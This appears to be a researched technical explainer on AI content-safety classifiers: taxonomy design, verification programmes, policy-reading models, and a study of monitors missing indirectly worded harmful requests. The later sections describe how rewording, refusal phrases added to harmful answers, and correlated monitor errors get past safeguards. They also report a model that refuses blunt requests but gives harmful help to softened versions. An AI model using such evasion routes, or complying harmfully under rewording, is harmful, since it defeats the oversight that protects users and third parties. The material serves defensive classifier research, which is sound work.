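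To check the new boundary, Anthropic sampled traffic about vulnerability finding and had a language model grade it. Opus 5 blocked far less of the defensive work than Fable 5 and only slightly less of the binary scanning. The sample came from requests that Anthropic's probes had picked up, so it can't be used to measure how often the probes miss a request. In a separate test on examples from the prohibited and high-risk groups, Opus 5's classifiers caught nearly as large a share as Fable 5's. The biology announcement has no such comparison. Anthropic reports the cyber result for all the categories together, however, so a large drop in one small category could go unnoticed.

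The system card also shows how often the classifiers interrupted hard technical work. FrontierBench v0.1 has 74 tasks in areas such as computational biology, physics simulation and mathematical proof, and Anthropic ran each five times per model.

| | Calls to the model flagged | Attempts with a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 5% | 4% |
| Fable 5 | 42% | 26% |

These figures don't isolate the effect of the source-code rule. Some of Fable 5's flags were probably for biology, because Anthropic published the results before the August revision and Opus 5 has much lighter biology safeguards. The share of attempts is a better guide than the share of calls, because the classifiers read the whole conversation and one suspicious passage can trigger them again on every later call. Even so, an interruption in about a quarter of attempts is a lot for work that was presumably harmless, and it is far above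 the average of under 5% of sessions that Anthropic gave at launch.

Anthropic expected Opus 5's cyber classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. This figure is unrelated to the 85% fall in biology fallbacks. Anthropic later relaxed the restrictions on the main model too, so Fable 5.1 can look for software vulnerabilities, although penetration testing, exploit generation and binary scanning still fall back. Anthropic reports about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. Elsewhere in the same announcement, it describes this as 60% fewer false positives, and attributes part of the drop to allowing vulnerability searches. That doesn't quite fit its own definition of a false positive, because allowing searches that the old rules covered changes the policy rather than improving accuracy.

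### Who is asking

The high-risk group contains activities that can be either crimes or paid work, depending on the setting. Anthropic says the difference depends on who is doing the work and under what authorisation. Neither can be reliably determined by a classifier from the text.

If a penetration tester and an intruder ask, in the same words, how to gain administrator rights on a server, the classifier has to give both requests the same score. When one in 50 people who send those words is an intruder, the most accurate score is a 2% chance of harm, and more training can't improve on that. The tester could add that the server's owner has approved the work, but so could the intruder. Supporting documents don't solve this, because an intruder can forge them.

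Verified-access programmes get the missing information from outside the conversation. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals apply for access with fewer blocks, for work such as vulnerability research and bug bounty hunting. Enterprise customers can also apply for permission to do penetration testing. The Life Sciences Verification Program does something similar for biology. Both programmes split a category by sender. If only one verified user in 10,000 were an intruder, the developer could answer verified users and still block the same request from everyone else.

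A developer can loosen safeguards for verified users without removing those safeguards entirely. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic planned to give a small number of researchers access without the biology and chemistry safeguards. The life sciences programme it later set up gives researchers Mythos 5.1 with more permissive safeguards designed for professional research.

The drawback is that many honest people have no quick way to prove who they are. In August, Anthropic was still limiting biology and chemistry researchers to its Opus models while it set up the life sciences programme with the US government. When Mythos 5.1 came out, only a set of US organisations could use it. An independent researcher or a scientist in another country might have had an equally good reason to want access. Verification also establishes who holds an account, not the purpose of each request, so it offers less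 protection against a dishonest employee or a stolen login. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* also mentions a less formal approach, in which the company is taking "account trust signals" into account as it refines its classifiers, but the article doesn't list those signals.

### Boundaries that follow the model

The help page for the Opus models also shows that a category can change with the model. Biology questions don't trigger a fallback in Opus 5, because Anthropic judges it less capable than Fable 5 at the long research projects that pose the greatest risk. Its successor, Opus 5.5, is better at biology, so Anthropic gave it classifiers similar to Fable 5's. The same virology question can get a direct answer from Opus 5 and a fallback from Opus 5.5, because Anthropic thinks the newer model's answer could do more harm.

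Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, keeps the main features of this system. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that it has recently expanded both verification programmes. According to the product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, most Claude apps send flagged biology requests to Opus 5 and flagged cyber requests to Opus 4.8. Security teams can apply to use Mythos 5.2 and several other models through the cyber programme, and life sciences researchers have a separate route to advanced capabilities.

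## Writing the list of categories for a content classifier

After deciding what to block, a developer needs a list of categories that a classifier can learn. Anthropic needed only four groups for its cyber rules because they cover one subject. A general-purpose classifier must cover subjects ranging from self-harm to copyright infringement, and published lists for such classifiers have between four and 2,940 entries. Much of this variation comes from the lists' different purposes.

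### Four lists and their purposes

Llama Guard, a family of open classifiers from Meta, has a fixed list of 14 hazards, according to a comparison in *GSPR* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Google's ShieldGemma has four. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes a list that NVIDIA wrote to label 34,248 prompts and exchanges for training classifiers. *Poly-Guard*, a benchmark for testing other people's classifiers, has a much longer list. It is unrelated to PolyGuard, a multilingual classifier.

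| List | Size | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 14 hazards | Labels the classifier reports when it runs |
| Aegis 2.0 | 12 core categories and 9 finer ones | Labelling training data |
| *Poly-Guard* | Over 400 risk categories, from more than 150 policy documents | Testing classifiers |
| *HaloGuard 1.0* | 2,940 subcategories | Generating training data |

A short list suits a classifier that reports its categories to an application, because the application needs a rule for handling each label and often a reason to give the blocked user. Ghosh and colleagues separated harassment from hate, and sexual content involving minors from other sexual content, because they expected customers to want to moderate these separately.

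Labellers who found unsafe content that fitted none of the 12 core categories could choose "Other" and describe the problem, and the team later sorted these descriptions into nine finer categories, such as malware, fraud and copyright. This is an easy way to find gaps in a list, but it finds only those that show up in the sample, and each of the nine new categories had few examples.

*Poly-Guard* needs a long list because the same heading can mean different things in different places. For example, a privacy violation on a social network differs from one in a personnel department. *Poly-Guard* used a software agent to collect policy documents from eight fields, including finance, law and education, and GPT-4o to extract more than 1,000 rules and group them into categories. Few applications could use a classifier that reported 400 categories, but a tester can use them to find gaps in a classifier's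 coverage. On categories drawn from Instagram's rules, 19 classifiers averaged an F1 of 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation.

Average F1 on the Instagram categories rose from 0.294 for the first version of Llama Guard to 0.605 for the fourth, and F1 on misinformation rose from 0.045 to 0.692. But F1 on hate speech fell from 0.777 in the third version to 0.734 in the fourth. Broader coverage may have reduced accuracy on a common harm, though Meta also changed the underlying models and training data between versions.

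### HaloGuard's construction and runtime labels

*HaloGuard 1.0* uses 2,940 subcategories as construction labels, but many of them describe safe requests. The list has 46 policies, and 17 of them cover ordinary requests, such as cooking and programming questions. The other 29 cover harms, but each also has a section for safe requests close to its boundary. In the policy on violence, 17 of the 32 subcategories are harmful. If the other harm policies have a similar proportion, the list contains about 1,300 kinds of harm.

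Construction labels specify which examples the dataset should contain, and they let a developer trace a failure to a particular gap in the data. A language model prompted for "harmful requests about violence" tends to produce a few obvious types, so prompting for each subcategory separately gives more variety.

The labels a classifier assigns at runtime determine how the application can respond. HaloGuard picks from 75 labels, each combining a safe-or-unsafe verdict with a policy. An application could automatically block a confident match for cyber abuse and send an uncertain match for legal or medical advice to a human reviewer. Each label has its own threshold, so false alarms can add up across them.

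### The arson example

One subcategory of HaloGuard's violence policy covers choosing and using accelerants, the flammable substances that help a fire spread. Its entry lists "accelerant", "flammable liquid", "pour pattern" and "ignition point" as surface cues, which are terms that harmful and innocent requests share. It also lists "benign confusions", the innocent requests that a classifier is most likely to mistake for requests about arson. These are analysing a fire investigation report, detecting accelerants in forensic science, lighting a campfire and teaching fire science.

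Suppose that 100 arson requests in a training set contain the word "accelerant" and only five harmless requests do. A classifier could flag every request with that word and be right about 95% of the time. Training would then do little to teach it anything else, and it would flag harmless requests from fire investigators who use the word.

HaloGuard's developers deal with this by writing a harmless counterpart, or twin, for each harmful subcategory. A harmful request might ask which accelerant makes a fire hardest to put out, and its twin might ask how investigators can tell from a pour pattern that someone used an accelerant. After the developers add 100 such twins, the word "accelerant" appears in 100 harmful requests and 105 harmless ones. The word then barely helps the classifier tell them apart, so the classifier has to rely on what the person wants to do.

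A broad category such as violence wouldn't reliably produce good hard negatives, the harmless training examples that closely resemble harmful ones. A harmless request about violence could concern boxing or *Macbeth*, and neither is likely to mention the pour patterns that arson investigators look for. The HaloGuard paper therefore calls fine categories a precondition for good hard negatives.

A developer can make safe twins of unsafe examples without thousands of categories, because a single example is narrower than any subcategory. *Poly-Guard* makes its twins by having a model rewrite each unsafe example with the same topic and a harmless intent. Subcategories are more useful for checking coverage. In HaloGuard, the software that assembles the data reports an error if a harmful subcategory has no twin.

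The arson entry also lists three ways of asking (directly, through role play or as a hypothetical), three levels of detail and three formats, which gives the generator 27 combinations to fill. A separate part of the violence policy covers figures of speech, such as a company that wants to "kill it in the market". The policies on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons don't require such a part, presumably because people rarely use terms like "nerve agent" figuratively.

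HaloGuard's developers write the harmless twins from nine legitimate angles, including legal, historical, journalistic and forensic ones. Most of these suit a professional or a scholar, so the classifier might learn to treat requests as harmless whenever they sound like one. It could then block a camper asking about damp firewood but allow an arsonist who writes like a professional. The developers partly guard against this by adding the same disguises, such as role play and claims of authority, to both harmful and harmless examples.

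### What HaloGuard's scores can't show

The smaller version of HaloGuard, with 0.8 billion parameters, has an average F1 of 90.9 across seven benchmarks, a false positive rate of 4.3% and a miss rate of 9.5%. PolyGuard-Qwen, the best of the other open classifiers compared, averages 87.0 and is almost nine times as large. HaloGuard's 4-billion-parameter version averages about 92. *HaloGuard 1.0* gives that version's false positive rate as 4.7% in one table and 3.5% in another.

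None of the experiments changes granularity alone, so they can't show how much of this lead comes from the 2,940 subcategories. The competing classifiers also differ from HaloGuard in training data, base model and size. HaloGuard's developers borrowed the style of real prompts from the training portions of several benchmarks, including WildGuard and ToxicChat, and the smaller model has its largest leads on those two, at 7.0 and 7.9 points. Familiarity with the benchmarks probably isn't the whole explanation, since the WildGuard classifier was trained on WildGuard's training data and still scored 7 points lower on the WildGuard test.

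A better experiment would train four copies of one model on equal numbers of examples. Two copies would learn from examples generated from the 46 broad policies and two from examples generated from the subcategories. Of the two copies trained at each level of detail, one would get harmless twins and the other ordinary harmless examples. This would separate the effect of granularity from the effects of data volume and pairing.

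The error rates also depend on the test. On the developers' own multilingual test, the smaller model misses 0.3% of harmful English prompts but flags 22.1% of harmless ones. In Indic languages, it flags 68.5% of harmless prompts, which the developers attribute to limited safety coverage in those languages.

The 9.5% miss rate may be an overestimate. HaloGuard's developers reviewed 1,420 errors and concluded that 77% of the apparent misses, but only 3% of the false alarms, were labelling mistakes in the benchmarks. One benchmark, for example, counts "Write a plan for world domination" as harmful. Correcting the labels reduces the miss rate to 3.1%. But the developers judged the labels against HaloGuard's own policy, so the corrected figure partly measures how well the classifier follows that policy.

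The developers acknowledge three risks of fine taxonomies:

- **Too few examples in some subcategories.** The developers' remedy is the targets and repeated examples mentioned earlier. The 1.26 million records work out at about 430 per subcategory, or roughly 160 in English.
- **Inconsistent boundaries between subcategories.** The lists of benign confusions help here, because they record which neighbouring requests should stay on the safe side.
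- **Wrong labels.** A language model checks each example against the policy, and the final decision depends only on whether the example is safe or unsafe. If someone files an arson request under assault, the classifier still learns that it is harmful. If someone files it under fire science, the classifier learns the opposite.

### How well people agree on labels

Human labellers also find some distinctions harder than others. Twelve people labelled Aegis 2.0, with at least three labels for each item. Ghosh and colleagues report agreement of about 74%, but they don't give separate figures for the safe-or-unsafe decision and the choice of category, although the difference matters.

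Suppose two people label 100 requests. They agree that 45 are safe and 45 are harmful, and they disagree about the other ten, so their agreement on safety is 90%. If they choose the same category for 36 of the 45 harmful requests, their agreement on the full label is 81%. If they use a finer list and choose the same category for only 27, agreement on the full label falls to 72%, while agreement on safety stays at 90%. Splitting categories can never raise raw agreement on the full label.

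The 74% could therefore mean that people often disagreed about whether something was harmful, or that they mostly disagreed about the kind of harm. Disagreement about kind would do less damage to NVIDIA's classifier, because it learned to judge prompts safe or unsafe from a majority vote. Some disagreement of this sort is almost inevitable when a list has separate entries for threats, violence and criminal planning. NVIDIA told labellers to choose the smallest set of categories that fitted.

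Overlap also affects how researchers score a classifier. Ghosh and colleagues report category accuracy as high as 94%, but they counted an answer as correct if it belonged to the same broad theme as the correct category. A developer who plans to send fraud to one team and malware to another should check accuracy on those exact labels.

### A finer list on the same data

NVIDIA's researchers also ran an experiment that comes closer to isolating the effect of granularity. They trained the same base model on the same examples, with the same safe-or-unsafe labels, and changed only the list of categories. The first list had the 12 core categories and "Other", and the second added the nine finer categories, which in effect split up "Other".

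The finer list raised average F1 from 0.787 to 0.803. Most of the gain came from XSTest, a set of harmful prompts and harmless ones that resemble them, where F1 rose from 0.789 to 0.847. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, F1 fell from 0.789 to 0.759. When the researchers added 5,200 examples of a model refusing harmful requests, the shorter list did slightly better on average, at 0.813 against 0.808.

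Better labels made a much larger difference. At first, the researchers gave each model response the label of the whole conversation, so a refusal of a harmful request counted as harmful. When a panel of language models labelled the responses separately, average F1 rose from 0.653 to around 0.8.

*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) tests whether fine-grained categories should influence a classifier's final verdict. The classifier makes a general safe-or-unsafe decision and also checks for 14 kinds of harm. The test kept the trained model fixed and let any detected harm category overrule a "safe" decision.

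| Test | F1, general decision only | F1, with 14 categories |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests (plainly harmful prompts) | 93.4 | 97.7 |
| HarmBench (harmful and adversarial prompts) | 95.8 | 99.0 |
| OpenAI's moderation dataset | 73.0 | 69.0 |
| Average over five prompt tests | 87.0 | 87.7 |

The categories caught harmful prompts that the general decision missed, but they also raised more false alarms on borderline ones. For model responses, the two effects cancelled out and the average stayed at 82.7. This is a small-scale version of the earlier problem with many detectors. Because the model had learned all 14 categories in both cases, the experiment doesn't show whether fine labels help during training.

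In both studies, the average gain from finer categories was less than two points, which is a weak reason to lengthen a runtime list. A stronger reason to add a category is that the application will handle content with the new label differently.

### A middle verdict

A developer can also add a level between safe and unsafe without changing the list of topics. Qwen3Guard, a family of classifiers from Alibaba, labels this level "controversial". According to *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, the classifier reports this level separately from the category of harm.

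The instructions for the "controversial" label in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) are mostly about ambiguity, although people often describe the label as a measure of severity. A prompt is controversial if it doesn't explicitly contain prohibited content but its intent, context or possible answers "could be misinterpreted". A response is controversial if it isn't explicitly harmful but could become risky or offensive for some audiences.

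A question about growing a pathogen and a joke in poor taste could both be ambiguous, but a developer would want to treat them differently because missing a harmful request about pathogens could do much more harm. The middle label is therefore most useful when combined with the category. With ten categories and two levels of concern, an application can have 20 different rules without any new topics. It could block controversial requests about weapons and allow controversial jokes.

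HaloGuard's taxonomy has a scale closer to severity. It assigns each harmful policy to one of four risk tiers, from "critical" for weapons of mass destruction to "sensitive" for subjects such as hate speech, where false alarms are a particular danger. The tier affects how much harmless material the developers put near the boundary. The tier applies to the whole policy, so a vague question and a detailed plan about the same weapon belong to the same tier.

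NVIDIA's equivalent of "controversial" is "Needs Caution", which labellers choose when they lack the context to decide. A developer can later count these examples as safe or unsafe. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that a gaming assistant might tolerate dark humour that a business product wouldn't. They counted "Needs Caution" examples as safe in all their experiments and left the stricter version for later work.

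*Poly-Guard* tested the permissive and defensive versions of the earlier Aegis classifiers. On rules for messaging platforms, the permissive version caught 49% of unsafe content, with an F1 of 59, and the defensive version caught 71%, with an F1 of 73. But about half of the benchmark's examples are safe. In ordinary traffic, where almost everything is harmless, extra false alarms would matter much more.

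### Classifiers that read the policy

Another option is to give the classifier a written policy with each request. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) introduces two open models that reason about whether content breaks a policy supplied by the developer. The developer can then change a category by editing the policy, without collecting new examples and retraining.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the approach for subtle subjects that small classifiers handle badly, and for developers who don't have enough examples to train a classifier for each risk. It suits cases where a good explanation matters more than a quick answer. TechInformed reports that OpenAI acknowledges classifiers trained on large labelled datasets can still do better on some complex risks, and that the approach can take too much time and computation to be practical for checking everything.

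A developer who can add policies so easily may keep adding them, and accuracy may suffer as a result. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a test that gives a model several policies at once and counts an answer as correct only if it is right about every policy. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3% and GPT-5 scored 43.2%, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*.

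Whether a score of 46.3% is poor depends on how many policies each test includes. With five policies and independent errors, a model that is right about each policy 86% of the time would get all five right about 47% of the time. With ten policies, the same score would require about 93% accuracy on each. Adding policies would therefore lower the score even if the model judged each one as accurately as before. To find out whether extra policies confuse the model, a developer should measure accuracy on one policy while adding others around it.

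To handle unfamiliar policies, Li and colleagues trained their classifier, GSPR, on 167 policies from 19 taxonomies. They varied the list of categories between training examples, always including the correct one, so that the model couldn't memorise a single list. Training rewarded the model separately for the right verdict and the right category.

The researchers compared this with RSafe, an existing method that uses a fixed list, and trained both on the same data. In one comparison, they rewarded only the verdict and changed only the prompt. Category accuracy on familiar taxonomies rose from 30% to 67%, while accuracy on the safe-or-unsafe verdict rose only from 84.2% to 85.5%. The new prompt also told the model to name a category, which may explain some of the gain. Adding the reward for categories and some worked examples raised category accuracy to 78%.

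On four benchmarks with unfamiliar taxonomies, the full version of GSPR got the verdict right 93% of the time and the category 80% of the time. Both figures are slightly higher than on familiar taxonomies, probably because these four benchmarks were easier. A fair comparison would use the same requests with both a familiar and an unfamiliar taxonomy.

The average also hides a poor result on HEx-PHI, one of the four benchmarks, where GSPR's verdict was right 97% of the time but its category only 58% of the time. Even the 97% is less impressive than it looks, because HEx-PHI contains only harmful requests, so a classifier that flagged everything would score 100%.

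NVIDIA's researchers also tested their classifier on categories it hadn't seen in training. F1 was 0.895 for medical advice and 0.875 for legal advice, but 0.722 for financial advice and 0.699 for prompts asking for sexual images. When they added training dialogues in which an assistant has to keep to permitted topics, all four scores improved. The score for sexual images rose the most, to 0.772. A developer who writes a new policy should test it on labelled examples before relying on it, since scores can differ considerably even between related categories such as legal and financial advice.

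## Training a classifier to hold its category under rewording

A request for help with arson belongs in the violence category whether the user states the aim bluntly or only hints at it. Classifiers often flag only the blunt version. Karne's study measured this failure with fixed thresholds and also tested whether better training data could correct it.

### One request in three wordings

The 647 harmful requests came from three public benchmarks. A language model reworded each one twice, giving three versions that differ in explicitness, including the original. The indirect version implies the aim, the direct version states it, and the blunt version also spells out the harm. Two language models, one of which had written the rewordings, checked that all three versions asked for the same thing. Two people then checked a sample of 100, and one agreed in 97% of cases and the other in all of them.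 They usually identified the indirect version as the least explicit, but they put all three in the intended order only about a third of the time. The contrast between indirect wording and the other two is therefore more reliable than the contrast between direct and blunt.

Karne sent each version eight times to Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google, and counted a request as answered if at least one reply gave the harmful help. The model answered 12 of the 647 requests in blunt wording, 71 in direct wording and 340 in indirect wording. It refused 344 requests in blunt wording but answered a softer version of them. For 297 of these, two automated graders both rated an answer harmful when judging it against the original request, so the model wasn't just answering a milder question.

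Models other than Gemma also show this instability. *OpenSafeIntent* gave models five paraphrases of each dual-use prompt, and on average 25% of these sets received both safe and unsafe replies.

The table shows how four classifiers handled the same requests, each with its threshold set to flag 1% of harmless WildChat prompts. The last two columns divide the indirect requests by how Gemma responded.

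| Classifier | Blunt requests flagged | Indirect requests flagged | Recall on indirect requests the model refused | Recall on indirect requests the model answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 15% | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 99% | 40% | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 99% | 54% | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 76% | 59% | 63% | 55% |

The last column matters most, because a monitor adds protection only when the model would otherwise have answered. Llama Guard 3 flagged about 95 indirect requests, but the model refused about 81 of those. Latent Guard compares a request's activations with averages for harmful and harmless requests. It and two probes flagged 43% to 45% of the indirect requests and 21% to 24% of the ones the model answered, which was no better than the stronger classifiers.

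gpt-oss-safeguard, which reads a written policy, was the least sensitive to wording. But it missed about a quarter of the blunt requests, and its scores crowd so close to the maximum that 17% to 25% of its verdicts changed from one run to the next.

Loosening the thresholds helps some classifiers much more than others. At a 10% false positive rate, WildGuard let through 39 of the 344 requests that had changed from refused to answered, down from 177, while Llama Guard 3 still let through 272. The thresholds that give a 1% false positive rate also depend on which harmless conversations are used to set them. On a second collection of harmless conversations, the same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of them. Resetting the thresholds to flag 1% of that collection raised the number of changed requests that Qwen3Guard let through from 245 to 330.

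### Are indirect requests just ambiguous?

A classifier might be right to give a hint less weight than an open statement of harm. If people couldn't recognise the harmful aim from the hint either, it would be unfair to count these cases as misses.

*What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (Karne and Balaji, 2026) compared classifiers with people on instructions for kitchen robots that differed only in the reason given for the task. Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard flagged 92% to 98% of the instructions that bluntly stated a harmful reason and 0% to 6% of those that only implied one. Human annotators recognised the harm in 82% of the implied cases.

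The comparison somewhat favours the people, who also labelled 10% of the harmless instructions as harmful, while the classifiers flagged none. When Karne and Balaji loosened the thresholds until the classifiers flagged about 10% of harmless robot instructions, most of the classifiers stopped at least half of the implied-harm runs. This made the gap much smaller, but people still did better. The experiment covers only five tasks and 51 harmful reasons, and it tests classifiers built for chat, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other uses.

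### Stacking monitors

Karne tested all 21 pairs of the seven monitors, blocking a request if either monitor flagged it. The best pair, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, let through 108 of the 344 requests, compared with 153 for gpt-oss-safeguard alone. But most of that improvement came from accepting more false positives. The pair's combined false positive rate was 1.8%, and at that rate gpt-oss-safeguard alone let through 116 requests, only eight more than the pair.

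With the combined rate held at 1%, the best pair of monitors let through 163, more than the best single monitor did. All seven together let through 184.

One reason is that in 15 of the 21 pairs, the two monitors missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were independent. For the best pair, though, the stricter thresholds were the bigger problem. Even with independent errors, that pair would have let through 149 requests, only four fewer than gpt-oss-safeguard alone. Averaging the pair's two scores instead reduced the number to 133, but none of the other 20 averages beat the best single monitor.

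### Why breadth doesn't prevent the misses

Most of these classifiers have very broad categories. One of the 14 in Azure's *Llama Guard 3 8B* is "Non-Violent Crimes". The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* lists nine for requests, and one of them, "Unethical Acts", includes hate speech, harassment and misinformation. An indirect request about fraud already falls under "Non-Violent Crimes", so widening the category wouldn't help a classifier that fails to recognise the request.

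Using fine-grained labels to generate training data doesn't guarantee protection against rewording either. Qwen's developers divided their policy into a fine taxonomy to generate training prompts, and they paired unsafe prompts with safe ones of similar sentence structure. The two prompts in their example pair differ in what the user wants to make but are equally direct. The developers also told the generator to include harm-related keywords, so most of the harmful examples may have named the danger openly. If so, the training data covered many subjects but too few ways of asking about them.

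Karne didn't vary scope or granularity, so the comparison with narrow categories remains open. The study can show how much a classifier improves when only its training data change.

An experiment inside Qwen3Guard suggests why the data matter. Karne measured how the classifier's activations changed, on average, when indirect requests were reworded bluntly, then added that difference to the activations for other indirect requests without changing their text. On requests that Gemma had answered, the flag rate rose from 26% to 100%. A random change of the same size left it at 26%. Adding a difference calculated only from harmless requests raised it to 96%, so the classifier seems to treat bluntness itself as a sign of harm. This is one intervention on one classifier, and other information about harm may exist elsewhere in its activations.

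### Training on rewordings

Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and kept the other 197 for testing. All three versions of each request stayed on the same side of the split. After each training run, Karne reset the threshold to a 1% false positive rate on ordinary WildChat prompts.

In the table, recall on hidden harm is the share of the 105 held-out indirect requests answered by Gemma that the classifier flagged. The next two columns give false positive rates on harmless requests in indirect wording and on XSTest, whose harmless prompts contain words such as "kill". The final column is average recall on 24 sets of harmful prompts from outside the study. OR-Bench is a collection of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse.

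| Training data | Recall on hidden harm | Indirect harmless prompts flagged | XSTest prompts flagged | Recall on outside sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Qwen3Guard) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests in original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
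| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings, plus OR-Bench | 91% | 2.1% | 8.3% | 44% |
| Harmful requests in original wording, plus OR-Bench | 4% | 0.0% | 9.6% | 33% |

Training on the harmful rewordings alone nearly eliminated the misses, but the classifier then flagged 16% of harmless requests that were worded indirectly. The 1% threshold didn't prevent this because ordinary chat contains few such requests, so these false alarms barely affect the overall rate.

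Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings reduced those false alarms to 1.1% and kept recall at 89%. Lowering the threshold is a poor substitute for this training, because the original classifier caught only 68% of the hidden harm even at a 10% false positive rate.

Karne found a similar pattern when training Llama Guard 3. Training on reworded harmful requests raised its recall from 5% to 99% but caused it to flag 38% of indirect harmless requests. Training on rewordings of both harmful and harmless requests gave a recall of about 90% and a false positive rate of 1.3% on indirect harmless requests.

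### Every style needs both labels

The results follow from how often each style of wording was labeled harmful in the training data. When only the harmful requests were reworded, the training set contained 450 indirect harmful examples and hardly any indirect harmless ones, so a classifier could treat indirectness as proof of harm and almost never be wrong in training. Adding 450 indirect harmless examples made that shortcut useless, because an indirect request was then equally likely to be harmful or harmless.

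Adding 1,350 OR-Bench prompts, all labeled safe, shifted the indirect examples toward the safe label, because these prompts tend to be indirect and close to harmful subjects. If all of them count as indirect, only about a third of the indirect examples were still harmful in the version with rewordings on both sides. In the version without rewordings, roughly 4% were, because few of the original harmful requests were indirect. The second classifier learned that indirect wording meant safe, and its recall on hidden harm fell to 4%.

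The damage was harder to see in the version with rewordings on both sides, and a developer who tested only on rewordings like those in the training set would have missed it. Recall on the held-out requests was 91%, slightly higher than without OR-Bench. But the version's gains on the outside sets disappeared, and its recall on harmful requests wrapped in persuasive arguments fell from 36% to under 4%.

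This limits the earlier argument for hard negatives, which work when harmful examples in the same style accompany them, as with the matched pairs in *HaloGuard 1.0*. Difficult harmless prompts from another source can introduce a style that the harmful examples lack. For a dangerous-pathogen monitor, the developer would need both indirect and blunt versions of harmful requests and of ordinary virologists' questions.

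Two other studies found similar effects. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, trained activation monitors on data whose harmless side included prompts from over-refusal benchmarks. The monitors became good at passing harmless requests that sounded alarming, but the training moved the false alarms to harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak, an attempt to get round a model's safeguards. With the threshold set on the alarming-sounding requests, one linear probe flagged 59% of the jailbreak-style prompts, while the models themselves refused only about 4%.

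Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, found that classifiers that check a model's answers can treat refusal language as a sign that an answer is harmless. In WildGuardMix, a public training set, all 10,651 refusals of harmful requests are labeled harmless. The labels may well be correct, but they mean that refusal language never appears alongside harmful content. In one test, adding refusal phrases to harmful answers changed the verdict of WildGuard, which was trained on this dataset, to harmless for 38% of them. Adding unrelated sentences did so for fewer than 1%. Refusal phrases changed the verdicts of two classifiers trained on the more varied safe answers in Aegis 2.0 for only 5% to 6% of answers.

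### The cost on harmless text with harm words

Even after training on rewordings of both harmful and harmless requests, Qwen3Guard flagged 9.4% of the XSTest prompts, compared with 0.4% before training. Training on the original harmful requests alone produced an even higher rate, so the rewordings weren't the cause. Words associated with harm appeared often in the harmful examples and hardly ever in the harmless ones, so they had become another cue for the harmful label.

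Karne added 450 harmless requests containing such words, each in three wordings, and the rate fell to 6.8%. Using all 1,500 available requests gave almost the same result, so a shortage of examples probably wasn't the main obstacle. It helped more to penalize the classifier during training whenever its verdict on a harmless example moved away from the original classifier's. This reduced the XSTest rate to 4.8%, with recall on hidden harm at 88%.

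But the additions also lowered recall on persuasive requests from 36% to 23%, which is still well above the original classifier's 8%. A developer has to decide whether missed requests or false alarms are worse for their product. On Llama Guard 3, the same additions reduced XSTest false alarms from 30% to 13%, still far above the original 1.6%.

The training data also needs to include ordinary harmless text. In one version, Karne replaced all of it with harmless requests containing harm words. The XSTest rate fell to 0.3%, but the classifier scored 7% to 11% of ordinary chat prompts close to the maximum. Restoring a 1% false positive rate required a threshold so high that recall on hidden harm dropped to 40%.

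### Limits of the training results

All the requests were single messages in English. Karne repeated the measurements of missed requests on a second target model, Qwen3-32B, which answered 482 of the indirect requests. But the training experiments used only two classifiers and one target model. Nobody tried to defeat the trained classifiers, and an attacker could look for styles that the three wordings don't cover.

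The same procedure produced the rewordings for training and testing, so the 89% recall may partly reflect training on one model's writing style. The classifier can't use that style alone to detect harm, because the harmless rewordings came from the same procedure. The gain on the outside sets is better evidence of a general improvement, although 21 of the 24 sets are reworded versions of one benchmark, SORRY-Bench.

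Biology is poorly represented in the study, which began with 714 requests and dropped 67. Those included 29 that the rewriting model refused to handle, and most of the 29 were biological. A developer of a pathogen monitor can use the method but shouldn't expect the same recall. Rewording also doesn't make up for having too few distinct harmful requests in a narrow category.

### Training for consistency or intent

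Adding paraphrases to the training data doesn't always help. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) expanded its training data partly by paraphrasing and found that the expansion alone had little effect on results on ToxicChat, a set of real user conversations.

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, trained classifiers to score paraphrases consistently, without new human labels. Their method applies to a model's answers, not users' requests. It generates several paraphrases of an answer, has the classifier score each one, calculates a single target from those scores, and trains the classifier to move every score towards it.

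The choice of target makes a large difference. Using the average score reduced the number of changed verdicts, but partly by pushing all scores towards "safe", and accuracy fell. Pinneri and Louizos instead adjusted the target to the spread of the scores, usually leaning towards caution. With this target, the larger Llama Guard 3 model changed its verdict under at least one paraphrase for 25% of answers, down from 45%, averaged over three confidence bands. Its accuracy on a separate benchmark rose from 72.5% to 74.5%.

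The results were more mixed on unfamiliar styles, such as legal language. Verdict changes fell from 58% to 37% among answers that Llama Guard 3 had confidently rated unsafe, but rose from 6.5% to 10% among those it had confidently rated safe.

Training a classifier for consistency can also make it wrong about versions it used to rate correctly. Suppose it rates nine versions of a harmful answer as safe and only the bluntest as unsafe. Training it toward a score near the majority's would make it pass the blunt version too. Karne's method avoids this by keeping the harmful label on every version of a harmful request, but it needs requests whose labels are already known.

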